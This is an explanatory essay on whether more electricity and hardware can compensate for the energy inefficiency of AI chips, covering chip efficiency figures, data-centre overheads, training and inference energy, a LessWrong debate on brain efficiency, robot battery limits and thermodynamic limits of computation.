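# Can more energy and hardware make up for inefficient AI chips?

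## Energy, power and computation in an AI system

Artificial intelligence runs on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks. The most common are graphics processing units (GPUs), chiefly from the American company NVIDIA, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Companies install hundreds of thousands of them in data centres that use as much electricity as cities. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, ranks first a site that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. It puts the power capacity of the computing equipment there at about 1,037 megawatts (million watts). San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

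The human brain uses far less power. It needs about 400 kilocalories of food energy a day, according to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, or roughly 20 watts; other estimates go down towards 10. Hard thinking barely changes the figure, since changes in brain activity often require extra energy equal to less than 5% of the resting level, according to *The restless brain*. At 20 watts per brain, the equipment at New Carlisle can draw as much power as 50 million brains.

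People draw opposite conclusions from this gap. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* argues that AI far beyond human ability is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future, because its computations would need much more energy than civilisation can supply. Others argue that builders can make up for inefficiency by buying more chips and electricity. Both sides rely on comparisons between brains and machines, and many of those comparisons contain unit errors.

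### Energy, power and operations

Power is the rate at which energy is used. Energy is measured in joules, and one watt is one joule per second, so a 60-watt lamp uses 60 joules every second it is on. Electricity bills use the kilowatt-hour, which is the energy that 1,000 watts deliver in an hour, or 3.6 million joules. A 20-watt brain uses about half a kilowatt-hour a day. The average American household used 10,791 kilowatt-hours in 2022, equivalent to a constant 1,232 watts. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) compares this with the 1,200-watt rating of a single NVIDIA GB200 chip.

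Computation, like energy, can be measured as a total or as a rate. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations done per second. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that training one of the most capable recent language models takes around 10^26 FLOP. Dividing a chip's FLOP/s by its power in watts gives its energy efficiency in FLOP per joule, since the seconds cancel.

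An efficiency figure is hard to interpret without knowing the precision, which is the number of bits used to store each number. The GB200 is rated at 2,500 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, according to the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis. The rate doubles to about 5,000 trillion at 8 bits and again to 10,000 trillion at 4 bits, the figure *LatentMoE* (2026) cites. Neural networks work well with low-precision numbers, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that the largest models are usually trained with 8-bit numbers. It also warns that NVIDIA's data sheets often quote speeds "with sparsity", a mode that doubles the figure by skipping half the numbers but that most workloads cannot use.

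*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* makes a popular comparison between the brain and Frontier, a supercomputer that does 1.685 × 10^18 FLOP/s on 21 megawatts, or 80 billion FLOP per joule. Precision also undermines this comparison, because Frontier's figure is for 64-bit numbers, which are necessary for physical simulations but not for neural networks. At 8 bits, a GB200 is rated at about 4 trillion FLOP per joule, about 50 times as much, though that figure is for the chip alone.

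### From the chip's rating to the electricity meter

A chip's rated power is the most its maker expects it to draw. A data centre draws considerably more than the sum of its chips' ratings, because every accelerator needs other machinery around it. Epoch AI has worked out these overheads for the GB200 from NVIDIA's specifications and surveys of data centres. The last row below also corrects for the speed that a real training job reached.

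| What the figure covers | Multiply by | Watts per GPU | Trillion FLOP per joule, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The GPU alone | | 1,200 | 4.2 |
| Whole server: ordinary processors, links, storage | 1.53 | 1,840 | 2.7 |
| Network switches and management computers | 1.14 | 2,090 | 2.4 |
| Cooling, lighting and electrical losses | 1.4 | 2,930 | 1.7 |
| The same, at the speed reached in training | | 2,930 | 0.36 |

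The server step agrees with a manufacturer's figure for a full rack. NVIDIA sells these GPUs in racks of 72, which would draw 132 kilowatts at 1,840 watts per GPU. The server maker Supermicro lists 125 to 135 kilowatts for such a rack.

The energy used for cooling is less certain. Engineers express it as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a facility's total energy use to that of its computing equipment. Epoch's 1.4 is for a site at peak load. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates an annual average of 1.145 at American facilities that serve AI, and Google reported an average of 1.09 across its own sites in 2025. At 1.145, the GB200 draws 2,400 watts at the meter instead of 2,930. New Carlisle's 1,037 megawatts also exclude cooling, and at the PUE of 1.2 that Epoch assumes for Amazon, the site could draw about 1,240 megawatts.

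The largest correction is for chips running below their rated speed. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 1,048 trillion FLOP/s per GPU when 256 GB200s trained DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese language model, with 8-bit numbers. That is 21% of the rated speed. The shortfall comes mainly from moving data between chips and from delays in the ordinary processors that send the GPUs their work. With all corrections combined, the useful arithmetic per joule of metered electricity is about a twelfth of what the data sheet implies. This estimate is somewhat too low, since a chip working at a fifth of its rated speed probably draws less than its rated power.

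The share can also change with software. Patel and Nishball trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on 128 of the older H100 chips, and software changes alone raised the share of rated 16-bit speed from 34% to 54% during 2024.

NVIDIA's newer Rubin chip is now in full production. By NVIDIA's figures, a 100-megawatt site holds 40,000 of them, or 2,500 watts of site power per chip. Each chip is rated at 17,500 trillion FLOP/s at 8 bits, which gives 7 trillion FLOP per joule of energy the site uses, four times the GB200's 1.7 trillion. At 16 bits, Rubin is less than twice as efficient as the GB200. The 2,500-watt figure depends on NVIDIA's power-management software, which shifts unused power from one chip to another so that more chips fit within the site's power limit.

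### Training a model and running it

An AI system uses energy in two phases, training and inference. In training, a program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model predicts its training data well. In inference, the finished model runs to answer requests. Each request takes a small amount of energy, and this energy use continues for as long as anyone uses the model.

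A training run needs a certain amount of energy, and the power it draws depends on how fast the developer wants to finish. At the GB200's 0.36 trillion FLOP per joule, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 78 million kilowatt-hours, the yearly use of 7,200 American households. Finishing in 100 days requires a steady 32 megawatts, while finishing in 10 days requires 320 megawatts. The final training run uses only part of the energy that goes into a new model. For the three developers that Ostrovsky shows, including OpenAI, it made up less than a quarter of research and development spending on computing, and experiments and discarded models took much of the rest.

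So it makes no sense to compare the energy of a training run with the 20 watts of a waking brain, because watts measure the rate of energy use and the ratio would depend entirely on how long the brain runs. The brain's 20 watts should be compared with the power a running model uses, and the energy of training with the energy a brain uses while learning. Over twenty years, a brain running at 20 watts uses 3,500 kilowatt-hours, about a twenty-thousandth of the run above. Even that comparison is debatable. Some of the brain's training happened through evolution, before birth, and it is hard to say how much of that to count. Developers can also copy a trained model as often as they like, while each child has to learn from the beginning.

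Running a model seems to take little energy per request. Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A human brain uses that much in under two minutes. Agents, which work through many steps on their own, need far more energy. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) cites an International Energy Agency estimate of around 50 watt-hours for an agent's task with reasoning, which is as much as a brain uses in two and a half hours.

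In total, inference already uses more power than training. Smith and colleagues attribute about 35% of the power draw of American AI servers in 2024 to training and expect roughly 20% in 2030. They assume that training servers average 80% of their full computing load, while inference servers reach only about 20% by 2030 because operators must install enough of them for the busiest hours. They also assume that an idle server draws about a fifth of its rated power. If a busy server draws all of its rated power, an inference server at 20% load uses nearly half its electricity while idle. Smith and colleagues had little measured data on how busy servers are, and industry experts gave them conflicting figures for idle power.

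### Three kinds of efficiency

"AI is inefficient" can refer to the chip, to the way the machine combines memory with arithmetic, or to the algorithm. These multiply:

useful work per joule = rated FLOP per joule × share of rated speed used × useful work per FLOP

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that chip efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year, doubling about every two years. The Landauer limit, the minimum heat released by erasing a bit, limits how little energy conventional computing can use.

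The second factor depends largely on memory. A GB200 can do 10,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, but its memory delivers only 8 trillion bytes a second, which is 16 trillion such numbers. To keep its arithmetic units fully busy, the chip must therefore perform 625 operations on each number it fetches. A language model writing for a single user performs only two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, for each token (a word or piece of a word), so the arithmetic units would be in use about 0.3% of the time. Operators increase this share by serving hundreds of users together, so that each fetch of the parameters is used for all of them, but each user then gets text more slowly.

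No single number describes how efficient a chip is at inference. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, examined tests of a pre-production Rubin rack by the cloud company CoreWeave. Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt as the latest chip from Blackwell, the generation that includes the GB200, when each user received up to 100 tokens a second, and about four times as many near 200. NVIDIA advertises a factor of up to ten. That figure holds at around 150 tokens a second and against a GB200 running software from 2025, so part of it comes from a year of software improvements that also benefit the older chip. Growth in computing capacity also depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

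Algorithmic efficiency, the last factor, is the amount of useful work a system gets from each operation. A common way to raise it is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many sub-networks, with each token passing through only a few. Qwen3-235B-A22B, the running example in *LatentMoE*, has 128 experts and uses 8 of them per token. About 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters are active at a time, so it needs roughly a tenth of the arithmetic of a conventional model of the same size. DeepSeek-V3 has the same kind of design, and sending tokens between experts on different chips is one reason its training used so little of the GB200's rated speed. The design lowers the second factor but can still make the system more efficient overall, because it raises the third by more.

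Nobody can apply this equation to the brain with confidence, because estimates of the brain's computation in FLOP/s differ by several orders of magnitude.

### What the question is

The main costs of computing are the equipment, including the buildings and networks around the chips, and the electricity to run and cool it. Whether more of both can make up for low efficiency depends on the goal. A developer might accept almost any price and power draw for early AGI (artificial general intelligence), the first systems able to do most human intellectual work. A cheap human-equivalent AI, which does one person's work at about that person's speed, is harder to achieve because its hourly cost has to compete with a wage. Running billions of them is harder still. At one kilowatt each, a billion would draw 1,000 gigawatts, while all the AI data centres in the world had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts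 at the end of 2025.

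## The argument that more energy and hardware can make up for inefficient chips

The case that low efficiency hardly matters, or the compensation argument, rests on four premises:

1. What an AI system can do depends on its algorithms and on the total computation that goes into it. The number of operations it gets from each joule makes no difference in itself.
2. Builders can raise total computation by adding chips and power.
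3. The extra cost is small beside the value of the work.
4. Builders can get the chips and the power in time.

The arithmetic behind the argument is short:

total computation (FLOP) = FLOP per joule × watts × seconds

A developer whose chips are a tenth as efficient can do the same total computation by drawing ten times the power or by running ten times as long. Either option works for training. But an AI that has to keep pace with a human worker can't take ten times as long, so the developer has to use ten times the power.

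People developed much of the argument in the comments on Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022), an essay on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality.

### Cannell and his critics

Cannell, who helped to build the GPU-rental marketplace Vast.ai, argued from physics that the brain is about as efficient as a conventional computer of its size and power can be. He thought this affected predictions of when AGI would arrive and how fast it would then improve. If the brain fell six orders of magnitude short of the physical limits, hardware could become about a million times more efficient after matching it. Cannell estimated that this would take perhaps two decades of ordinary progress, but AI systems improving their own hardware might do it much faster. If the brain is already close to the limits, engineers will use up most of the possible improvement just to match it, and a sudden takeoff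 becomes less likely.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, doubted that efficient hardware had to come first. He expected algorithms that matched the brain in some respects but used far more energy, because people are happy to run them on "huge banks of GPUs" that draw hundreds of kilowatts. He thought fast improvement might come from better code, more training or more hardware. He did not include better chips, because a sudden takeoff would last months at most and new chips take longer to make.

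A user called Vaniver questioned whether energy is the right measure of efficiency, since a brain that does very well per joule may do badly per dollar or per hour. The brain evolved when calories were scarce and cooling was difficult, but running a 200-watt GPU at home costs very little. Anyone can also add a second GPU to a computer, whereas a body is limited to one brain.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, went furthest and wrote that energy efficiency was not relevant to predicting the future of AGI. He imagined a system that used 10,000 times as much energy per computation as the mathematician John von Neumann, but was smarter than him in every way and thought a thousand times faster. Nobody, he suggested, would care about its electricity bill. He had the impression that energy made up less than 10% of the cost of computing. If so, chip designers could use more energy to make chips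 faster or cheaper to manufacture. In the forum's vocabulary, energy was a constraint but not a "taut" one, meaning that cheaper or more plentiful energy would not by itself yield more AI.

On the less favourable of his two readings, Cannell estimated that such a system would draw 100 megawatts and take about a month to train. Electricity would cost $5,000 an hour, and the total bill would be perhaps $10 million. A month at 100 megawatts uses 72 million kilowatt-hours, close to the 78 million that a run of 10^26 FLOP uses on GB200s, so developers now pay for roughly as much energy as Cannell assumed in his expensive case.

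Cannell conceded the main point, writing that energy cost was probably not a tight constraint on early AGI. When a commenter asked him in 2023 why builders couldn't overcome inefficiency by using more material and energy, he agreed that brute force could make up for some of it and said he had never believed otherwise. But he still claimed that world power supply would later cap the number of AIs, and that energy would become a larger part of the cost of computing as chips got cheaper to make or kept their value for longer. He also claimed that an AI that had to compete with human workers could not be wildly inefficient, and that a robot would have even less room for inefficiency.

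For early AGI, then, Cannell and his critics accepted much the same premises. Cannell disputed premise 3, that the cost is small, where AI has to undercut a wage, and premise 4, that supply arrives in time, where the number of AIs has to grow fast. Byrnes also had doubts about supply, but only the supply of chips. He expected the world to run out of GPUs long before it ran out of electricity for them, and Cannell agreed in 2023 that GPU production was by far the tighter bottleneck.

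They also disagreed about which ingredient in premise 1 was missing. Cannell thought it was the algorithms, and that developers with the right knowledge could already have trained AGI on about a thousand GPUs. Kokotajlo thought developers would more likely reach AGI by scaling up models on huge supercomputers, well before anyone found such efficient methods. The compensation argument is stronger if Kokotajlo was right, because money buys computation directly, whereas it makes up for missing algorithms only to the extent that more computing helps researchers find them or manage with cruder ones.

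### The cost of an agent

Cannell estimated that a thousand brain-sized agents would need about a megawatt, or 1 kilowatt each, and that power and cooling for one agent would cost about $2,000 a year. The $2,000 looks too high, because 1 kilowatt for a year is 8,760 kilowatt-hours, which cost $876 at 10 cents each. The bill would reach $2,000 only if electricity cost about 23 cents per kilowatt-hour or cooling more than doubled the energy used. With the average overhead that Smith and colleagues estimate for American AI facilities, the bill would be about $1,000.

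Renting the hardware, including electricity, came to $5,000 a year per agent at Vast.ai's prices and at least $20,000 for the GPUs that data centres use. At the corrected cost of $1,000 a year, electricity is 20% of the cheaper rental and at most 5% of the more expensive one. Kokotajlo's figure of under 10% therefore fits data-centre GPUs but not the cheaper cards.

Cannell thought an AGI costing $20,000 a year would have little or no advantage over low-paid physical labour and perhaps a tenfold advantage over programmers and researchers. He argued that even this advantage would not last, because buyers would bid up the price of GPUs until chip factories caught up. This is a fair objection to premise 3, but it doesn't show that energy is the binding constraint. If GPU prices rise and electricity prices don't, electricity becomes a smaller share of the total cost. Kokotajlo replied that $2,000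 a year is very little to pay for AGI. He granted that an agent less intelligent than a dull human would not transform the economy at $20,000. But he expected that a little more research, taking a few years or maybe only days, would produce one smarter than a smart human at the same price.

The electricity bill would be similar on current hardware if an agent still needed one GPU. A GB200 draws about 2,400 watts at the meter, or 21,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which cost $2,100 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. But nobody knows how many GPUs a human-equivalent AI would need. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the answer depends on how many tokens an AI uses per unit of useful work, which researchers have measured poorly. The International Energy Agency estimates that an agent's task uses 50 watt-hours, which costs half a cent.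 Replacing an hour of human work would therefore take half a cent of electricity if it required one such task, and $5 if it required a thousand, which is still below most hourly wages in rich countries.

### How large a gap money can cover

Kokotajlo and Cannell agreed that an AI that used a billion times as much energy as a brain would be hopeless, while one that used a thousand times as much would be acceptable. The table shows the annual electricity cost of running a human-equivalent AI continuously in these and some other cases, assuming a 20-watt brain and electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. It excludes hardware costs.

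| Energy use relative to a brain | Power | Electricity per hour | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 2 kW | $0.20 | $17,500 ÷ 10 = $1,750 |
| 1,000 times | 20 kW | $2 | $17,500 |
| 10,000 times | 200 kW | $20 | $175,000 |
| 1 million times | 20 MW | $2,000 | $17.5 million |
| 1 billion times | 20 GW | $2 million | $17.5 billion |

An AI a million times less efficient than a brain would be too expensive to use as an employee, but a developer trying to show that AGI is possible could easily pay for it. If it were a billion times less efficient, a single AI would take two thirds of the capacity of all AI data centres that existed at the end of 2025.

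Competition with wages puts a much lower limit on how inefficient chips can be. Byrnes at first wrote that the electricity for a server using 10,000 times a brain's power would still cost less than the Massachusetts minimum wage of $14.25 an hour. He had assumed that a brain uses 12 watts. A reader objected that 20 watts was the better figure, which raises the cost to $20 an hour, and Byrnes changed his claim to 1,000 times. Cannell had independently named 10,000 times as a gap that would keep AI from competing with people. The two disagreed about much else but put the limit in about the same place.

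In one sense, premise 1 holds even for the last row of the table, since a machine that drew 20 gigawatts would be just as capable as an efficient one. But the premise makes efficiency irrelevant only while more power is available, and power is always limited, whether by a budget or a grid connection. Once a developer reaches that limit, total computation in a given time is proportional to FLOP per joule, so efficiency determines what the system can do.

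To make this point, Kokotajlo compared energy efficiency to "cheese efficiency", which he wrote matters too, in the sense that an AI that consumed a billion kilograms of cheese a second would not be viable. Nobody designs AI around cheese efficiency, because real designs come nowhere near that limit. Cannell called the analogy nonsensical because computation is itself a way of organising energy. He was right that the two differ, since an AI can do without cheese and every gain in energy efficiency saves some money. But Kokotajlo's claim was about how much money those gains save. Cannell put the efficiency gap between GPUs and the brain at about a hundredfold, and closing a gap of that size completely would save 20 cents an hour.

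The energy gap also depends on what one counts as human energy use. Cannell noted that his 1-kilowatt agent used 100 times as much as a brain, which he put at 10 watts, but only 10 times as much as a whole body. Another participant in the debate estimated that the American food system uses about 500 gigawatts to feed 330 million people, or 1,500 watts per person, which is more than Cannell's agent uses. Cannell added that a worker costs four or five orders of magnitude more than the energy the worker uses. For a whole person, the difference seems nearer three orders of magnitude, since a 100-watt body uses a cent's worth of energy an hour at electricity prices and an hourly wage of $25 is 2,500 times that.

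### Birds and planes

Vaniver gave the aeroplane as an example of a successful but wasteful machine. Planes use far more energy than birds to fly a long way, but jet fuel is cheap and passengers care about how long it takes to get from New York to London. Aviation developed fast, though someone who reasoned from the efficiency of birds would have expected it to develop slowly.

The comparison holds up fairly well in numbers, at least for modest gaps. AI Impacts (2020), a research project that has compared human engineering with evolution, multiplied the weight of various fliers by the distance they travel per joule. The wandering albatross manages about 2.2 kilogram-metres per joule, nearly four times the Boeing 747's 0.6. The Wright brothers' first plane managed only 0.04, about 50 times less than the albatross, but it still flew. If one ignores weight and counts only distance, the albatross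 beats the 747 by a factor of more than 100,000, but few people would judge an airliner that way. Per kilogram, aviation began with a gap of nearly two orders of magnitude, which is about the size of the gap that Cannell saw between GPUs and brains, but it offers no precedent for a gap of six orders of magnitude.

Kokotajlo had already made a longer argument from the same comparison in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*. He wrote that evolution would have made the brain efficient whether or not intelligence requires efficiency. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy, hamper movement and make birth harder, so evolution would have favored a compact design even if a big, crude one worked as well. The brain's efficiency is therefore almost no evidence that AI will be hard to build. A critic would have to show both that AI needs this efficiency and that engineers won't soon achieve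 it.

Kokotajlo also explained how extra power can substitute for insight. With engines a hundred times as powerful for their weight, almost anyone could have built a flying machine, such as a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip. Leonardo da Vinci's machine would have failed even with such an engine. Extra power doesn't make a bad design work, but it makes a workable one easier to find. Kokotajlo expected larger neural networks and longer training to help AI researchers in the same way. He considered flight weak evidence, since it is one case and might not be typical.

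His own data complicate the argument, because flight arrived at about the time when engines matched bird muscle in power per kilogram. That is also a kind of efficiency, and early aviators could not make up for a lack of it by adding engines, because every engine has to lift its own weight. So aviation had to wait for better power per kilogram, while fuel economy could come later. Data centres don't have this weight constraint. The nearest equivalent for AI is probably computation per dollar, which determines how large a system a given budget can buy.

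Kokotajlo linked to this essay in his exchange with Cannell, then said this was a mistake because the essay didn't contradict Cannell. Cannell also expected the first AGI to be less efficient than the brain. He thought his argument made an early arrival more likely, since an efficient brain can't be doing much more computation than current GPUs do. He forecast that competition would later push builders towards "neuromorphic" chips, which combine memory and arithmetic as the brain's synapses do. One reader commenting on *Brain Efficiency* objected to calling such chips brain-like, comparing it to thinking a fighter jet resembles a sparrow because both have wings.

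### Whether any kind of computation will do

All of these people assumed that a chip could do the brain's work if it did enough operations. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta rejects this assumption, and with it premise 1. In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), she calls a system practically medium independent if someone can write a formal description of it that accounts for everything the system is known to do and could feasibly be run on a fundamentally different material. She thinks ordinary computers meet this definition but the brain probably doesn't.

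Chirimuuta's argument starts from the energy needed for signalling. An arm that is either raised or lowered can signal one bit. If the angles in between also count, the same arm can signal much more, but the code then depends on how arms move and is hard to transfer to, say, a candle. Because energy was scarce, brains would have evolved to use as many properties of living cells as they could, including the chemistry at synapses that artificial neural networks leave out. A digital machine would have to simulate all of that, which could take more energy than anyone could feasibly supply. Chirimuuta concludes that human-like AGI will not happen without dramatic breakthroughs in bioengineering or in new kinds of computing hardware.

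Kokotajlo and Chirimuuta both start from the fact that evolution selected against waste. Chirimuuta concludes that the brain's abilities are tied to its materials, so copying them elsewhere would take an impractical amount of resources. Kokotajlo instead concludes that we can learn little from the brain about how efficiently a different design could do the same job. Chirimuuta's argument is persuasive about copying a brain in full, but weaker against AI that does intellectual work by other means. Language models already do a good deal of such work on digital chips without the brain's chemistry. To refute premise 1, she would need to show that some work people want from AGI depends on biological details that these models omit.

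### Getting the chips, and carrying the power

Premise 4 can be checked against a prediction from 2023. A critic suggested to Cannell that a superintelligent AI could build itself a brain the size of a factory. Cannell replied that a typical 1-gigawatt power plant could run about a million GPUs. He estimated that NVIDIA was making fewer than 100,000 high-end GPUs a year and would have to grow about tenfold before anyone could fill such a site, which would probably cost over $100 billion. By 2026, Amazon's site at New Carlisle had passed a gigawatt. Builders needed about three years to reach the scale that Cannell had called unachievable with the supply of the time, which is quick for heavy industry but far too slow for a takeoff that lasts weeks.

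Robots are the clearest exception to the compensation argument, because premise 2 fails for them. A robot that works away from a socket has to carry its energy, and good lithium-ion batteries store about 250 watt-hours per kilogram. Eight hours of computation at a brain's 20 watts would take about 0.6 kilograms of battery. Cannell's 1-kilowatt agent would need 32 kilograms, and a system that used 1,000 times as much power as a brain would need 640. Robot builders face the same problem as the early aviators, since every added battery is also more weight to carry. Cannell thought this partly explained why robotics lagged behind other AI, and he expected it to lag until brain-like chips arrived.

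The problem is smaller for some machines than for others. A car can carry a kilowatt of computing without much trouble, because driving takes many times more power. A walking robot can leave slow planning to a data centre, though it then depends on a radio link. It only has to keep the fast control of its limbs on board, because it can't wait for a distant server when it starts to fall.

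## How close chips and brains are to physical limits

A robot builder who can't add more batteries has to rely on chips becoming more efficient. Engineers have improved chip efficiency for decades, but they can't do so forever. Any machine that erases information must release a minimum amount of heat, and today's chips are much closer to the limits of their transistors and wires than to this minimum.

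### The least heat a computer can release

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always releases heat. Suppose a memory cell holds either a 0 or a 1, and a circuit resets it to 0 without checking which. Before the reset the cell could be in two states, and afterwards it can be in only one. Physicists express the number of possible states, W, as an entropy of k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. The reset therefore lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2. By the second law of thermodynamics total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much. Surroundings at temperature T gain an entropy of Q/T when they absorb an amount of heat Q, which gives

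Q ≥ kT ln 2

At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, the Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit erased. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) gives it as about 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule. A GB200 at its rated speed uses 2.4 × 10^-13 joules for one 8-bit operation, enough to erase 80 million bits at the Landauer limit, which is more than any multiplication needs to erase. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that an ideal chip using CMOS, the type of circuit in nearly all processors, would switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors for a 4-bit operation.

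A working chip can't operate at the Landauer limit, because random thermal motion can flip its bits. An energy barrier protects each bit, and the chance that a random kick overcomes a barrier of height E is about e^(−E/kT). A barrier at the Landauer limit, kT ln 2, gives a chance of one half. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's Rubin has 336 billion transistors and runs at 2.38 billion cycles a second. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, the chip makes about 2 × 10^26 switches a month. To keep errors down to one a month, each barrier has to be about 61 kT high, nearly 90 times the Landauer limit.

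A circuit that raised and lowered its barriers slowly could recover most of the energy stored in them. But a transistor in an ordinary chip switches in about a ten-billionth of a second, and the chip drains the charge away, so nearly all of the stored energy turns into heat every time.

### Wires and the cost of moving data

Wires probably account for more of a chip's energy use than transistors do. A wire and the metal around it form a capacitor, which has to fill with charge before the voltage on the wire can rise. If the capacitance is C and the voltage V, half of the energy supplied turns into heat while the wire charges, and the other half does so when it discharges. Each change of the signal therefore costs

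E = ½CV²

Wires on chips have a capacitance of about 2 × 10^-13 farads per millimetre. At 0.7 volts, a typical supply voltage, each signal change uses 49 femtojoules (4.9 × 10^-14 joules) per millimetre, which is 17 million times the Landauer limit. Making a wire thinner barely lowers its capacitance per millimetre. Ho and colleagues found that this figure stayed about the same in industry reports from 2007 to 2022. Smaller transistors therefore save wire energy mainly by allowing shorter wires.

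Lowering the voltage would help more, since the energy depends on its square. But transistors stop working well at low voltages. A transistor is a switch that blocks electrons with an energy barrier, and the voltage on its control terminal, the gate, sets the barrier's height. Some electrons have enough thermal energy to get over it anyway. Their number falls tenfold for each kT ln 10 added to the barrier, which corresponds to 60 millivolts at room temperature. Even a perfect transistor of this kind therefore needs 60 millivolts for each factor of ten between its on and off currents.

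In theory, transistors can still switch at 36 millivolts. But the "on" current would then be only about four times the "off" current, and Ho and colleagues think the necessary error correction would cancel the energy savings. According to studies they cite, energy use is lowest at about 0.2 volts, though another study puts the practical requirement at 0.5 volts: 0.2 to keep leakage low and 0.3 to deliver enough current. At 0.2 volts, a millimetre of wire would use 4 femtojoules, a twelfth of today's figure, but the chip would run much more slowly.

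Leakage has become a smaller problem. By Ho and colleagues' figures, a chip with as many transistors as NVIDIA's H100 would leak 520 watts with older flat transistors and about 0.01 watts with the best fin-shaped ones, whose gate wraps around the channel.

Because wires cost so much, moving a number can take far more energy than doing arithmetic on it. Ho and colleagues give these rough figures for modern processors:

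| Operation | Energy in femtojoules |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | 150 |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 600 |
| Reading one bit from main memory | 5,000 |
| Sending one bit to another chip | 1,000 to 10,000 |

Reading a 16-bit number from memory takes 80,000 femtojoules, about 500 times as much energy as one operation on it. A chip has to use each number hundreds of times before the arithmetic uses more energy than the reading. Serving many users together also saves energy, because the chip can reuse numbers it has read for several users.

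### Cannell's tiles

Cannell tried to derive the energy use of wires from the Landauer limit. In *Brain Efficiency* he treated a wire as a row of tiles about 1 nanometre long, roughly the quantum wavelength of an electron with an energy of 1 electronvolt (1.6 × 10^-19 joules). In his model, each tile copies a bit from its neighbour, and each copy takes the energy needed to handle one bit reliably, which he put at about 1 electronvolt. A millimetre contains a million tiles, so a wire should use about 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. With a tenth of the voltage and heavy error correction, this would fall to about 10 femtojoules. Real chips use amounts in this range, and Cannell took the match as strong support for his model.

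He then applied the model to the brain. His figures imply that the brain has about a million kilometres of wiring, which carries 10 bits a second on average and would need about 1 watt. He estimated that the synapses, the junctions where one neuron influences another, would need another 0.1 to 1 watt. Since he thought the brain used 10 watts in all, *Brain Efficiency* concludes that it is within about a factor of ten of the practical limit for its size.

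He estimated that GPUs could still become 10 to 100 times more energy-efficient. A GPU sold in 2021 used a few hundred electrons to represent a bit, though one might be enough, so it drew 100 watts when its switching in theory required only 1. But single-electron transistors would still need wires between them, perhaps ten minimal segments each, which brings the possible improvement closer to tenfold.

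One commenter questioned how a synapse could be near any thermodynamic limit. It passes on a signal by releasing thousands of molecules and letting ions flood through a membrane, and the cell then has to pump them all back. Cannell replied that a synapse does something like a multiplication with analog quantities, and that precision requires many particles. With N particles, random variation is about 1 part in √N, so distinguishing 256 levels, or 8 bits, takes about 65,000 particles. He used 100,000 as a round number. His answer explains the large number of ions only if thinking requires multiplications of that precision. Another reader pointed out that the energy needed to reproduce what a synapse does may be very different from the energy needed to think.

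In 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had given a talk on Cannell's ideas, offered a prize for the best technical scrutiny of them. More than 100 comments followed. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, his announcement of the results, lists four winners, who received $150 each. Cannell paid part of the prize money. Gietelink Oldenziel judged entries on whether they added substantial new arguments, and described his assessment as a layman's.

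Byrnes, one of the winners, rejected the tiles. In standard electrical theory, a wire's behaviour depends on its resistance, capacitance and inductance per unit of length, and once these are known, the wavelength of its electrons makes no difference. In his example, the voltage of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long rises over a tenth of a nanosecond. A signal crosses the wire in around a picosecond, a hundred times faster than the voltage changes, so the voltage rises along the whole wire together. Under Landauer's argument, copying a bit over an unknown old one releases heat because it reduces four possible combinations to two. That reduction doesn't happen on Byrnes's wire, because neighbouring tiles never hold different values.

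Another winner, the user spxtr, looked for a real cable that would break the supposed minimum. Ege Erdil, a third winner, had suggested this test, though he doubted it would succeed. spxtr's calculation sent 1 watt at 5 gigahertz through 100 metres of commercial coaxial cable, which turns a little over 0.9 watts into heat. The amount of information that can get through depends on how far the remaining signal stands above thermal noise:

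capacity = bandwidth × log2(1 + signal power ÷ noise power)

This gives about 160 billion bits a second, so the cable loses roughly 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, nearly 200 times less than Cannell's lower figure of 10. The award announcement quotes spxtr as saying that chips use 10 to 100 femtojoules because of engineering constraints, not a theoretical minimum. The cable's low loss disproves the supposed physical minimum, but the cable is too thick to connect transistors, and a receiver would have to read extremely faint signals to reach the theoretical capacity. Sending a signal along a short wire on a chip still takes ½CV² of energy.

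Cannell's prediction may have looked so good because chips run near the voltage at which his model agrees with the standard formula, ½CV². At 1 volt, both give 100 femtojoules per millimetre. But energy is proportional to voltage in his model and to voltage squared in the standard formula, so at 0.1 volts his model gives 10 femtojoules per millimetre and the standard formula gives 1.

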